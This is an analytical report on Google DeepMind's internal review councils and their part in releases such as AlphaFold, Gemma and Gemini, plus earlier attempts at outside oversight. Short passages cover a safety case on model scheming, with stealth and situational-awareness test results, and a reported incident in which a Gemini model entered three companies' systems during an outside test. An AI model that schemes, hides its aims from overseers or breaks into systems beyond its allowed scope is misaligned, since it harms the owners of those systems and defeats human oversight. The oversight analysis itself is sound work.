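The company wrote most of these documents itself, usually to accompany a launch, so they leave out anything it abandoned. Several mention the RSC or its predecessor. No known source links the AGI Safety Council to a decision about a named model.

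| Date | Matter | Body named | Published reason or finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AlphaFold's code and protein structures | Institutional Review Committee | Wide scientific benefit, little added danger | Endorsed and released |
| By October 2023 | SynthID watermark | RSC | The council can act as a "catalyst" for safeguards | Google DeepMind built the tool |
| From December 2023 | First Gemini models | RSC | Assessment of benefits and harms | Reviewed and released |
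| February 2024 | First Gemma models | Internal review under the AI Principles | Significant benefits; risk of misuse low or manageable | Released for download |
| By April 2024 | Bias tests for models that handle images and video | Internal reviews, cited as an example of the two councils' role | Existing tests were inadequate | New tests |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | RSC | No material increase in risk over similar tools | Feedback given; released through a free server |
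| August 2024 | Imagen 3 | RSC | Review of performance before launch | Released |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 models | RSC for general safety results; no approver named for the cyber response plan | No CCL reached; cyber alert threshold crossed | Released while the plan was under way |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | No approver established | Reported alert for chemical and biological risks | Released |
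| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None in Google's summary | Google "deemed it safe to deploy" | Released |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None in the model card's passage on cyberattacks | Alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | Released |

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which biologists otherwise have to work out through slow, expensive experiments. DeepMind released the system's code and a public database of predictions in 2021. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public account of any project's review. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, and his co-authors included Lila Ibrahim, the RSC's co-chair.

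DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its members could suggest that DeepMind change or slow a line of research. For AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

DeepMind was initially cautious about the harm that people might do with the predictions, by accident or on purpose. The specialists persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers would remain. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free and widespread access.

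Their advice also changed the contents of the database. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. The specialists wanted to keep them, with a clear measure of confidence for each part of a structure, and DeepMind agreed. The decision helped biologists because, as The Next Web explains, low confidence is a good sign that a protein has no fixed shape.

The committee then "endorsed a set of AlphaFold releases", including two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, a database run with the European Bioinformatics Institute, and partnerships with researchers on neglected diseases. The database at first covered every protein in the human body and held more than 200 million structures by September 2022. DeepMind knew of no misuse at that point.

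"Endorsed" suggests that the committee's agreement mattered, but a committee can also endorse a decision that others have already made. The account describes the specialists' arguments in some detail but none of the committee's discussion, so it is impossible to tell whether any member had doubts. The best-documented change made the release larger, because the specialists persuaded DeepMind not to withhold data.

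The AlphaFold review is a poor guide to ordinary reviews. DeepMind called AlphaFold one of its most complex and rewarding projects, and few projects receive advice from 30 outsiders. Companies are also more likely to describe reviews of their successes than of their failures.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, can also predict how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other molecules. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard et al., 2024) describes a review that closely matches the process in the October 2023 letter to the British government. The Responsible Development and Innovation team prepared an Ethics and Safety Assessment with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts. The RSC reviewed it and "provided further feedback on the release". By then the laboratory had consulted more than 50 experts over the course of AlphaFold's development, in fields from virology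 to national security.

Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model was safe to release because it did not materially increase risk compared with other advanced structure-prediction tools that were readily available. They also stressed that AlphaFold does not design new proteins, the ability of biological AI tools that most worries biosecurity specialists. The comparison with existing tools resembles the argument about competitors that Google later allowed in the Framework. It was reasonable here because AlphaFold 3 joined several published methods, but it depends on a judgment about how much better the new tool is.

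The council's feedback is not public. Scientists received free access to most of the model's abilities through a website, and Google DeepMind planned a narrow trial of screening users' requests for biological risks. The council may have suggested the screening, or staff may have planned it before the council met. Griffin and colleagues judged the model safe, so safety was probably not the only reason for limiting access.

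They write that the RSC had worked closely with the research teams since before AlphaFold's first release in 2021. In 2022, DeepMind described the Institutional Review Committee as having that role, so the company probably renamed the committee and treats the two as one body.

### Early Gemini, Gemma and Imagen

The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), was published in December 2023 and later updated to cover the largest model, Ultra. It describes two separate reviews. The Responsible Development and Innovation team assessed the models' possible benefits and harms, and the RSC reviewed those assessments. The Google AI Principles team, which worked for the parent company, then assessed products built on the models, such as the Gemini Advanced chatbot.

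The model assessments covered sexual or violent content, child safety, stereotypes, the use of image and video analysis for surveillance, and wider environmental and economic effects. Google does not report what the council thought of them. It does report that product reviews of the version of Ultra sold to developers led to extra safety tests on business data and extra protections in the product, including default safety filters. Those reviews were part of Google's product process, not the RSC's work.

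Google also says that staff write an internal model card for "each approved version" of Gemini, which implies that someone approved versions of the model. Google does not identify the approver, and says in that passage only that the responsibility and safety reviews had finished.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that RSC members met before the first Gemini release to learn about the tests whose results they would soon receive, so that they could interpret them properly. The senior people on the council evidently expected to read the results themselves, so their review was less likely to be purely ceremonial. The meeting also suggests that some members did not yet know the tests well.

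The tests were assurance evaluations, which a group separate from the model's developers runs before a decision on release. The developers never see the prompts. If they did, they could train the model to do well on those questions, and a good score would no longer be evidence of safe behaviour in general. They have their own tests for day-to-day improvement and receive only general findings from the assurance group. Because that group did not build the model, its results partly address the worry that developers help write the file the council reads.

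The same authors write that the councils' role includes steering and requesting work on safety. As an example, they describe reviews of early models that handled images as well as text, which showed that the laboratory needed better ways to measure discrimination across different kinds of input and output. The laboratory then adopted existing tests and developed new ones. In one kind of test, evaluators show the model a photograph of a person and ask about the person's education, which a picture usually doesn't reveal. A model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

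These reviews seem to have had a lasting influence. In 2025 Google was still testing models for such baseless guesses. It found fewer of them in Gemini 2.5 than in Gemini 1.5, but the models tended to guess more often about people with lighter skin. A council that asks for a test may therefore affect many later models without ruling on them.

Weidinger and colleagues mention the AGI Safety Council in the same passage but do not say which council made which request. They cite a company web page dated 2023 for the AGI Safety Council's role, which is slight evidence that it existed before the end of that year. Their paper also describes a third internal group, the Human Behavioural Research Committee, which checked that people hired to test models had training, limits on their hours and a right to opt out. Tests involving these people needed ethical and legal "approvals" before they could begin.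 For models, the laboratory usually wrote of the RSC's review instead.

The council's role in the open Gemma models is less clear. When Google (2024) released the first of them, it wrote that it had carried out a systematic internal review under the AI Principles. Google releases a model only if the benefits are significant and the risks of misuse are low or it can reduce them. According to Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), the tests before release covered fairness, privacy, weapons, cybersecurity and a model's ability to copy itself.

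This decision had unusually lasting effects because Google cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google wrote that it still weighed benefits and risks in broadly the same way, with adjustments for a model that now accepted images, and that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. That is mildly reassuring, but people who misuse a downloaded model have no reason to tell Google, and Google has little means of noticing.

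*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's paper on a model that generates images from text, contains the strongest public wording about the RSC's power. It states that before a launch the RSC reviews a model's performance "to make release decisions". The natural reading is that the council decides, but the phrase could also mean that the review informs whoever decides. Engineers and researchers wrote the sentence to describe a process, and they had no reason to consider who had the formal authority.

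If the natural reading is right, version 2.0 of the Framework was not the only public text that gave a council a power to decide. In that case, either the 2023 letter, in which the council only made recommendations, understated its role, or the role grew during the following year. The phrase is some evidence because Google used it about an actual launch, but one sentence in a technical report cannot outweigh the repeated use of "advises" and "recommendations" elsewhere.

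### Gemini 2.5 and the alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented model that crossed an alert threshold while version 2.0 of the Framework was in force. That version required bodies such as the two councils to approve the response plan.

Google was slow to publish its evidence. According to Fortune, the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, criticised its lateness and its "meager" account of the safety tests. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version of the model. Google mentions the RSC in that report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which was available by July.

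For Gemini, results from the assurance evaluations went to the RSC "as part of model release review". Google's Gemma model cards reportedly use similar wording, but only the Gemini wording is certain. The Gemini results also went to product teams to help them choose protections such as filters.

The council would have received mostly favourable results. The models met or improved on the launch thresholds that specialist teams had set for child safety. In most formats they broke Google's content rules less often than earlier generations did. They did worse when a prompt included an image than with other formats, and slightly worse when their step-by-step reasoning was visible.

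The child-safety thresholds are the closest the report comes to a fixed standard for release. Specialists set them in advance, so the council may have had little to decide on that subject. For most other risks, the report contains no score at which a model would fail, and a reviewer would have to judge whether the evidence as a whole was good enough.

In the developers' own automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, broke the rules on prompts with images 6.4 per cent more than Gemini 1.5 Flash, though it did better on English text. Google had deliberately trained the new models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and wrote that this could affect the automated scores. When staff checked the flagged answers by hand, they found that most were false alarms or minor. Google's explanation may well be right, but a council should question it, because the people offering it also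 wanted the model to be more helpful. Google does not report whether council members asked about it.

The more serious finding came from dangerous-capability tests, in which Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 hacking challenges covering skills such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection. The model solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, which Google rates at the level of an experienced professional. It had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. It solved only 1 of 13 challenges in another hard set.

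Google concluded that the model had not reached a CCL but had crossed the alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. A revised model might reach the CCL within a few months. Google wrote that it was "putting in place a response plan", with more frequent tests of hacking ability and faster work on safeguards. Google had already made the model generally available by then.

Google does not name an approver in its account of the threshold and the plan. If the company followed its own rule, at least one governance body approved the plan then or soon afterwards. The rule did not require the release to wait for approval. This is the only well-documented occasion on which the AGI Safety Council might have used an approval power, and there is no public evidence that it did.

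Google mentions the RSC at the end of a passage on general safety tests, before the separate passage on the Framework. Read literally, the mention shows only that the council received the results on content, child safety and bias. The council may have seen the hacking results as well, since it would be odd to hide the most serious finding from senior leaders reviewing the same release.

The people who set the alert thresholds also influence whether a council hears about a model at all. To test Gemini 2.5 Pro on AI research, Google gave it five machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours, omitting two others from the same set because they needed internet access. The model's best solutions scored between 50 and 125 per cent of the best human ones, and it beat experts on two tasks. It still didn't cross the alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance because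 it expected AI systems to find such short tasks especially easy. That reasoning is sensible, but because the model stayed below the threshold, no response plan was necessary and the approval rule did not apply, whatever a council member might have thought of the results.

Google DeepMind researchers had also written a safety case arguing that their models were not yet capable of scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people who oversee it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation.

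Outside reviewers later examined that safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google had cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers found the company's documents ambiguous about whether it had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as a piece of research.

The reviewers had studied the safety case closely, so their confusion is better evidence than silence in a press release. If specialists cannot find out whether a safety case was part of a release decision, ordinary readers cannot expect to learn which council accepted it. One innocent explanation is that Google held that the model had reached no CCL, and the rules at the time required an accepted safety case only for models that had. The reviewers also relied on a version of the Framework published after the model card, so some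 of the ambiguity may come from comparing a release with later rules.

In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. It reportedly crossed the alert threshold for helping people with chemical or biological weapons. The same approval rule applied, because version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework remained in force for another seven weeks. It is also not established who approved the plan for this model.

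### Gemini 3 and the events of 2026

Gemini 3 Pro came out under version 3.0 of the Framework, which no longer named anyone to approve a response plan. Google wrote in February 2026 that a report published with the launch explained how it had tested the model and why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". It didn't say there who made that judgment, but the Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate.

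ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reproduces a passage from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. In it, Google wrote that it had done extra tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro had again crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The newer model was better at hacking but still below the CCL. About its response, Google wrote only that it continued "to deploy mitigations in this domain", and the passage does not mention either council.

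ConductAtlas calls this the second consecutive generation to cross the alert threshold. Counting Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is at least the third flagship model in a row, although Google changed the definition of the CCL in between. A reviewer learns less each time from an alert that every new model sets off. The model's distance from the CCL matters more, and Google doesn't give that distance in the passage. If a council still received response plans, it would by now have approved several similar ones, or one plan that staff keep updating.

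Google DeepMind has also published fewer full safety reports than it has launched models. A copy of its safety page from after April 2026 lists only one, for Gemini 3 Pro.

The latest known document to connect the RSC with a named model is the Gemini 2.5 report from July 2025, about two months before Google removed the councils from the Framework. Google DeepMind continued to describe the council's work in general terms after the report.

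The two changes could have the same cause. If Google moved release decisions from the RSC to the Launch Review forum during 2025, it would have had reason to stop mentioning the council in both places. Or the technical writers may just have changed their template. The company's wording for the council's role had already varied. DeepMind's committee "endorsed" releases in 2022, the RSC "reviewed" assessments in 2023, it reviewed models "to make release decisions" in 2024, and staff "reported" results to it in 2025. This sequence suggests that the council gained influence and then lost some, but different teams wrote the descriptions for different purposes.

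A council might have intervened in three later events in 2026, but it is not established whether either had any part in Google's decisions. Google reportedly shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and it reportedly gave only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon at first. It also had to respond after a Gemini model reportedly entered three companies' systems during an outside test.

Each event also has ordinary explanations. A company may shelve a model because it performs poorly or because a better one is nearly ready. It may restrict a first release because it lacks the computing power to serve everybody, or because it wants experts to test the model before the public does. Security staff and lawyers would respond to a break-in before any review council did. Still, the Argon decision best fits the RSC's documented job of the three, because a restricted first release is the sort of condition the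 RSC could recommend.

### Why the lack of a refusal proves little

Model cards cannot show how often a council rejects a model, because the company writes them only for models it releases. The cards would cover only approved models even if the reviewers had turned down half of all proposals.

A strict council could also have most of its effect before it needed to refuse a project formally. Suppose a team wants to build a tool that identifies people from photographs, but drops the idea when a colleague mentions that the council rejected something similar last year. The council never reviews the project, and nobody outside hears of it. Or the Responsible Development and Innovation team asks for stronger safeguards in the draft assessment, the developers add them, and the council approves the improved version. The council has real power in both examples, but neither adds a refusal to its record.

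The public record would be the same if the RSC were weak. Its members could read the assessment, ask a few questions and agree to a release that the head of the laboratory already wanted, and the company could still accurately report that it had reviewed the model.

How strongly the lack of publicly known refusals suggests a weak council depends on how likely a refusal was to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict council has refused ten projects and each refusal had a 2 per cent chance of coming to light. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a weak council that had never refused anything. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of a weak council from 50 to about 55 per cent.

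If each refusal has a 20 per cent chance of becoming known, the probability that all ten stay secret falls to about 11 per cent, and the same person should be about 90 per cent confident that the council is weak.

The lower figure seems closer for research projects and collaborations, which few reporters follow and which often have no public name. But a long delay to a flagship Gemini model would probably become known, because journalists track release dates closely and the Wall Street Journal has obtained internal messages about a matter as minor as a team's transfer between divisions.

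The cause of a flagship model's delay might not become public. A model can be late for many reasons, and the people who know that a council objected may be few and bound by confidentiality. In August 2026 the press reported delays to Google's models alongside the change of leadership, without attributing the delays to either council. So even for flagship models, the lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that the councils rarely block a launch, and it does not rule out that they have delayed one.

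Google has reasons both to publish a refusal and to keep it private. A published refusal would be good evidence that the company takes its own rules seriously, and it would do the company little harm if the project were old. But it would also reveal plans to competitors, show that the laboratory had proposed something unacceptable, and prompt people to compare the refused project with those that passed. In 2022 DeepMind wrote that its committee regularly suggested work to "change or slow", but it gave no example of slowing.

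The lack of published conditions is somewhat more telling than the lack of refusals. Google DeepMind has credited its reviewers with encouraging a watermark and, less directly, with new tests for bias. It evidently likes to publicise their influence when they add to its safety work. It could also have reported, without embarrassing anyone, that the RSC had asked for a smaller first release or another month of testing. A strict council should have imposed many such conditions over the years, but no known document attributes one to the RSC.

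That is a reason to doubt that the RSC often imposes burdensome conditions on the launches Google describes in public, but it is weak evidence about the council's effect on early research. It is hard to draw even the first inference about the AGI Safety Council, because outsiders do not know of any model it has considered.

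## Earlier attempts to give DeepMind outside oversight

As far as anyone outside knows, both councils consist entirely of company staff. DeepMind's founders originally wanted outside oversight. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, they asked for an ethics board, and for years afterwards they sought a legal structure that Google would not fully control. DeepMind also appointed outside reviewers for its health business in 2016, and Google announced an external advisory council for its AI work in 2019. All four attempts had ended by the spring of 2021.

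### The ethics board promised in 2014

News of the board came out with news of the sale. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) cited two people familiar with the deal who said Google had agreed to set up a board to make sure nobody abused the technology. Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind, and the competition presumably helped the founders get a promise that few buyers would make. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, pressed hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis.

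Neither company published the terms. The fullest account is *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, which relied on unnamed sources. They described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give a panel control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the laboratory ever created it. One source said that all three founders sat on the panel. If that account is right, the board had much more formal power than either present council, but it might have had nothing to do for decades. Hassabis seems to have seen it as a precaution for later. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, he said he was setting up the board "inside Google" to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI while his researchers were "still playing Atari games".

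Google never published a list of members. Suleyman told a conference in 2015 that he agreed it should, and that he had said so to Larry Page. Two years later the Guardian was still asking for basic facts in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

Accounts conflict on whether the board ever met. In 2021 a person close to the discussions told reporters that it had never convened. But Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk and Mallaby's book both describe a 2015 meeting at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX, attended by outsiders including Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. These accounts could all be accurate if the SpaceX meeting was an advisory session and the board described in the contract was never formally created. According to his chief of staff at the time, Musk left thinking that Google had no intention of limiting itself, although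 he was by then a critic of Google's approach to AI and soon became a competitor.

In December 2015 Musk and Hoffman were among the first backers of OpenAI, which set out to rival DeepMind. Google now had a good reason not to brief them again, because they were funding a competitor. No later meeting of the board is known. The episode also showed why it was hard to recruit outsiders, because few people in 2015 knew enough about AGI to supervise DeepMind, and several of them wanted to build AGI themselves.

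### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

In February 2016, DeepMind founded a health division and announced a panel of independent reviewers. The division's main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors and nurses when a patient's test results suggested sudden kidney damage. It used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and no AI.

Suleyman chose the nine original reviewers himself and wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". None had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge and the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, whom the others elected chair.

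The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes the panel's powers. The reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda and had a budget of £50,000 a year, which they could spend on any expert without asking DeepMind. When they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind paid the difference. They read the company's hospital contracts without the redactions in the public versions. The security firm they hired went inside DeepMind's data centre and found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The company's only condition was that they publish a report every year.

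The panel's hardest subject was a data transfer made before the panel existed. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams. Journalists, led by *New Scientist*, drew attention to the arrangement in April 2016. In July 2017 Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the trust had broken data protection law.

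The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion, which found that DeepMind had only processed the data on the trust's behalf and had not broken its contracts or breached confidence. They therefore treated any breach of data protection law as a matter for the hospital. The regulator took the same view of DeepMind's legal role, so the panel was probably right on the law. But this approach meant that the reviewers did not judge the decision that had angered the public most. They did criticise the lack of clarity in the original agreement with the hospital, and reported their lawyer's view that DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would get the records. DeepMind was harsher about itself in a statement after the ruling, writing that it had underestimated the rules around patient data and adding, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

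Quartz reported in 2017 that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, even after speaking to its staff and inspecting its systems. The reviewers were part-time and unpaid, and most were not AI specialists.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) went further in its second report, setting out twelve principles for judging the company, including reasonable profit, openness with staff who raise concerns, and avoiding monopoly. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by them. The panel then complained that outsiders could not tell how DeepMind Health meant to make money, and worried that hospitals might become locked into its systems. It also asked what the company meant by its promise that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", since a breast-screening project was due to use Google's cloud.

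Their most far-sighted question concerned Alphabet. They asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if its parent told it to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive changed course. They recommended that the company find ways to make its public commitments hold after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where the law did not bind it. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" and said they made the division better. (This was Dominic King, who helped to run DeepMind Health, and not Helen King of the RSC.)

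The panel's terms also changed that year. The reviewers had said that unpaid work was unsustainable and that Suleyman's personal selection of members was too ad hoc, so the two sides agreed on a fee of £6,157 a year for each member and a joint panel to nominate new ones. DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, kept the final decision on appointments. The reviewers also accepted the company's request for at least five working days' notice before they published anything outside the annual report. Each change was reasonable on its own, and newspapers routinely give companies time to reply. Together, the changes made the panel somewhat more dependent on the company, which now paid its members and could reject a candidate it found too critical.

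In November 2018, five months after the panel's second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google's new health division. The panel ended with the move. A DeepMind spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. Critics accused the company of breaking its promise to keep patient data away from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data, but this did not address the closure of the panel, whose reviewers had asked in June what would happen if the owners changed their minds.

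### Google's council of 2019

A few months later, Google tried an outside council of its own. On 26 March 2019, Walker (2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was to complement the company's internal reviews under the AI Principles and advise on difficult subjects such as facial recognition. It was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The council was for Google as a whole, so it would have affected DeepMind's work indirectly at most.

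Google picked the eight members. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* lists them, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. The dispute was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported on an open letter in which Google employees called for her removal and described her views as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat.

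Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) notes that the council had not yet met. In a note added to the original announcement, Google wrote that the council couldn't function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The council ended before it gave any advice, so its failure is weak evidence about whether external advice works. It does show how fragile the council was. Google had presumably included James so that the council would represent a range of political opinion, a defensible aim for a body advising a company with billions of users. But it had not agreed the membership with its employees or any outside organisation, so nobody else had a stake in defending the choice. Google could have replaced one member or let the council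 meet before deciding its future, but it chose to end the council and needed no one's permission to do so.

### The negotiations for a separate structure

DeepMind's founders had meanwhile been looking for a way to make a promise that the parent company could not later withdraw, a problem the health reviewers had raised in 2018. They sought to do this by changing who owned the laboratory.

Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces the central passages of a Wall Street Journal report from that May, which was based on people familiar with the plans. DeepMind's founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. British nonprofits that incorporate usually do so as a company limited by guarantee, which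 has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails, and its directors don't have to earn anyone a return.

Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's story, gives more of the terms in her book *Supremacy* (2024). DeepMind wanted to become what it called a "global interest company" and put most of its effort into social aims such as medicine and climate. Alphabet would have kept an exclusive licence to DeepMind's technology, so Google's products would still have benefited. Accounts of the talks also mention limits on use, including a ban on using the technology for weapons and surveillance. This would have put into a contract the kind of rule that Google later dropped from its AI Principles, which it could change alone. DeepMind told employees about the plan in 2017 and, according to press reports, registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for it.

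Much less is known about how the new company's own board would have worked. The press described a board of Google executives, DeepMind executives and outsiders, but no published document shows how the seats would have been split or what powers each group would have had. These details matter more than the legal form, because if Google's representatives could have outvoted the others, the arrangement would have been a more elaborate version of what already existed.

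In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Later press reports identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. That council may be the "Responsible AI Council" named in the 2023 letter to the British government, or its predecessor, since both were made up of senior people at the parent company and had similar jobs.

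Google's main reason for refusing, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, was the amount of money it had put into the laboratory. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of debt that year. From Google's side, the founders were asking it to keep paying for the research but give up ownership of the results in return for a licence that outsiders might restrict, which few companies would accept. The founders could answer that Google had known their views when it bought the laboratory and had agreed to an ethics board partly because of them.

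*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described DeepMind's merger with the Brain team as an attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. Since the merger, separating DeepMind from Google would mean taking Gemini out of Google, so the idea seems unlikely to return in anything like its old form.

### How the four compare

| | Who appointed the members | What they could see | Whether they could publish | Who could dissolve it |
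|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board (2014) | Unclear; Google and DeepMind's founders agreed to create it | Unknown | No sign that they could; names never published | Perhaps neither side alone, if the reported contract was binding |
| DeepMind Health reviewers (2016–2018) | Suleyman; from 2018 a joint panel nominated, with DeepMind's final approval | Unredacted contracts, staff, systems, data centre | Yes, and they had to each year | DeepMind and Google |
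| Separate legal structure (sought until 2021) | Never settled in public | Never settled in public | Never settled in public | Google could refuse to create it, and did |
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Google | Nothing, since it never met | Google planned to publish a summary | Google |

The health reviewers scored best in every column except the last. They are also the only group whose work outsiders can read and judge. Their two reports contain more criticism of DeepMind than all the company's published statements about the RSC and the AGI Safety Council, partly because the reviewers were free to write it. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) called such access very unusual for a technology company, and it still is.

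The ethics board seems to have had no more practical effect than the advisory council, even though a contract should be harder to cancel than a committee. The likely reason is that nobody was in a position to enforce the contract. The parties were Google and a company that Google was about to own, and the founders who cared about the terms became Google employees. To enforce them in court, the founders would have had to sue their employer because a board wasn't meeting to oversee a technology that did not exist yet.

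### The case for leaving it to the directors

As far as the press could establish, Google objected to outside control for financial reasons, but accountability is a better argument for its position. Company directors are legally answerable for what the company does. They can see the whole business and order a project to stop, and shareholders can remove them or in some cases sue them if they ignore an obvious danger. Outside reviewers risk little beyond their reputations. Giving them a veto would separate the power to decide from responsibility for the result, and they might block too many product launches because they wouldn't bear the cost.

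OpenAI's history gives this some support. It had roughly the arrangement DeepMind's founders wanted, with a nonprofit board controlling a commercial laboratory. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Google could fairly say that legal control by outsiders had proved disruptive and weaker than it looked. The founders' side might say that OpenAI's board lost because it depended on one investor's money and computers, which is why DeepMind had wanted long-term funding settled in advance.

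The argument from directors' duties also depends on what section 172 of the Companies Act requires. Directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders, and "have regard" to other matters, including the community and the environment. DeepMind's shareholder is its parent group. *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement for the laboratory's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, follows the law closely. It reports that the directors acted in good faith to promote the company's long-term success and considered its stakeholders. A member of the public who thinks the directors gave too little weight to the danger of a model can't sue them under that section, because they owe the duty to the company.

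DeepMind's directors are accountable mostly to its owner, whose instructions worried the health reviewers. Alphabet's directors answer to a wider group of shareholders, though Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes.

The argument from directors' duties is strong only against outsiders who can overrule management. The DeepMind Health reviewers never had or asked for that power. They could look at what they liked and publish what they found, but the company made every decision. Directors' duties did not prevent that arrangement in 2016, and they would not prevent Google from letting a few outsiders read the two councils' files on the same terms.

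## Are the councils independent of product pressure?

As far as the public record shows, no outsider has the rights over the RSC or the AGI Safety Council that the DeepMind Health reviewers had over their division. Both councils advise the company that employs their members, so neither is formally independent. Employees can still give advice that costs their employer money, but there is much less evidence on whether these two councils do so than on their formal independence.

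### Seven tests

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Research on internal audit is also useful. Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules and controls its risks, and they normally answer to the company's board.

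The seven tests below combine the two kinds of research. "Documented" means Google or Google DeepMind has published the answer, "reported" means the press has, and "unknown" means no public answer has been found.

| Test | RSC | AGI Safety Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the members? | Documented in part: two co-chairs, and senior leaders who rotate. Reported: one co-chair changed jobs in January 2026 | Documented in part: only Shane Legg |
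| Who appoints and removes them? | Unknown | Unknown |
| To whom do they report? | Unknown, presumably the head of Google DeepMind | Unknown, presumably the head of Google DeepMind |
| Can they block a project? | Documented mostly as advice; one Google paper mentions "release decisions" | Documented for response plans from February to September 2025; unknown since |
| What can they see? | Documented: written assessments and some test results. Reported: staff who assess risks fear losing access | Documented only as a plan: a manager's reports and project reviews |
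| Are rulings published? | Documented for a few approvals, without the council's reasoning | Unknown; no published ruling has come to light |
| Can outsiders appeal or check? | Unknown; no procedure is public | Unknown; no procedure is public |

The answer to the first test changed this year. Lila Ibrahim was chief operating officer when she became known as the RSC's co-chair. She is now Google DeepMind's first chief AI readiness officer, a post she took in January 2026, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Progresso com responsabilidade* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Google DeepMind’s Chief AI Officer Got the Job With No AI Training* describes her task as preparing institutions and society for AI's effects. Google DeepMind's web page still gave her old title in March.

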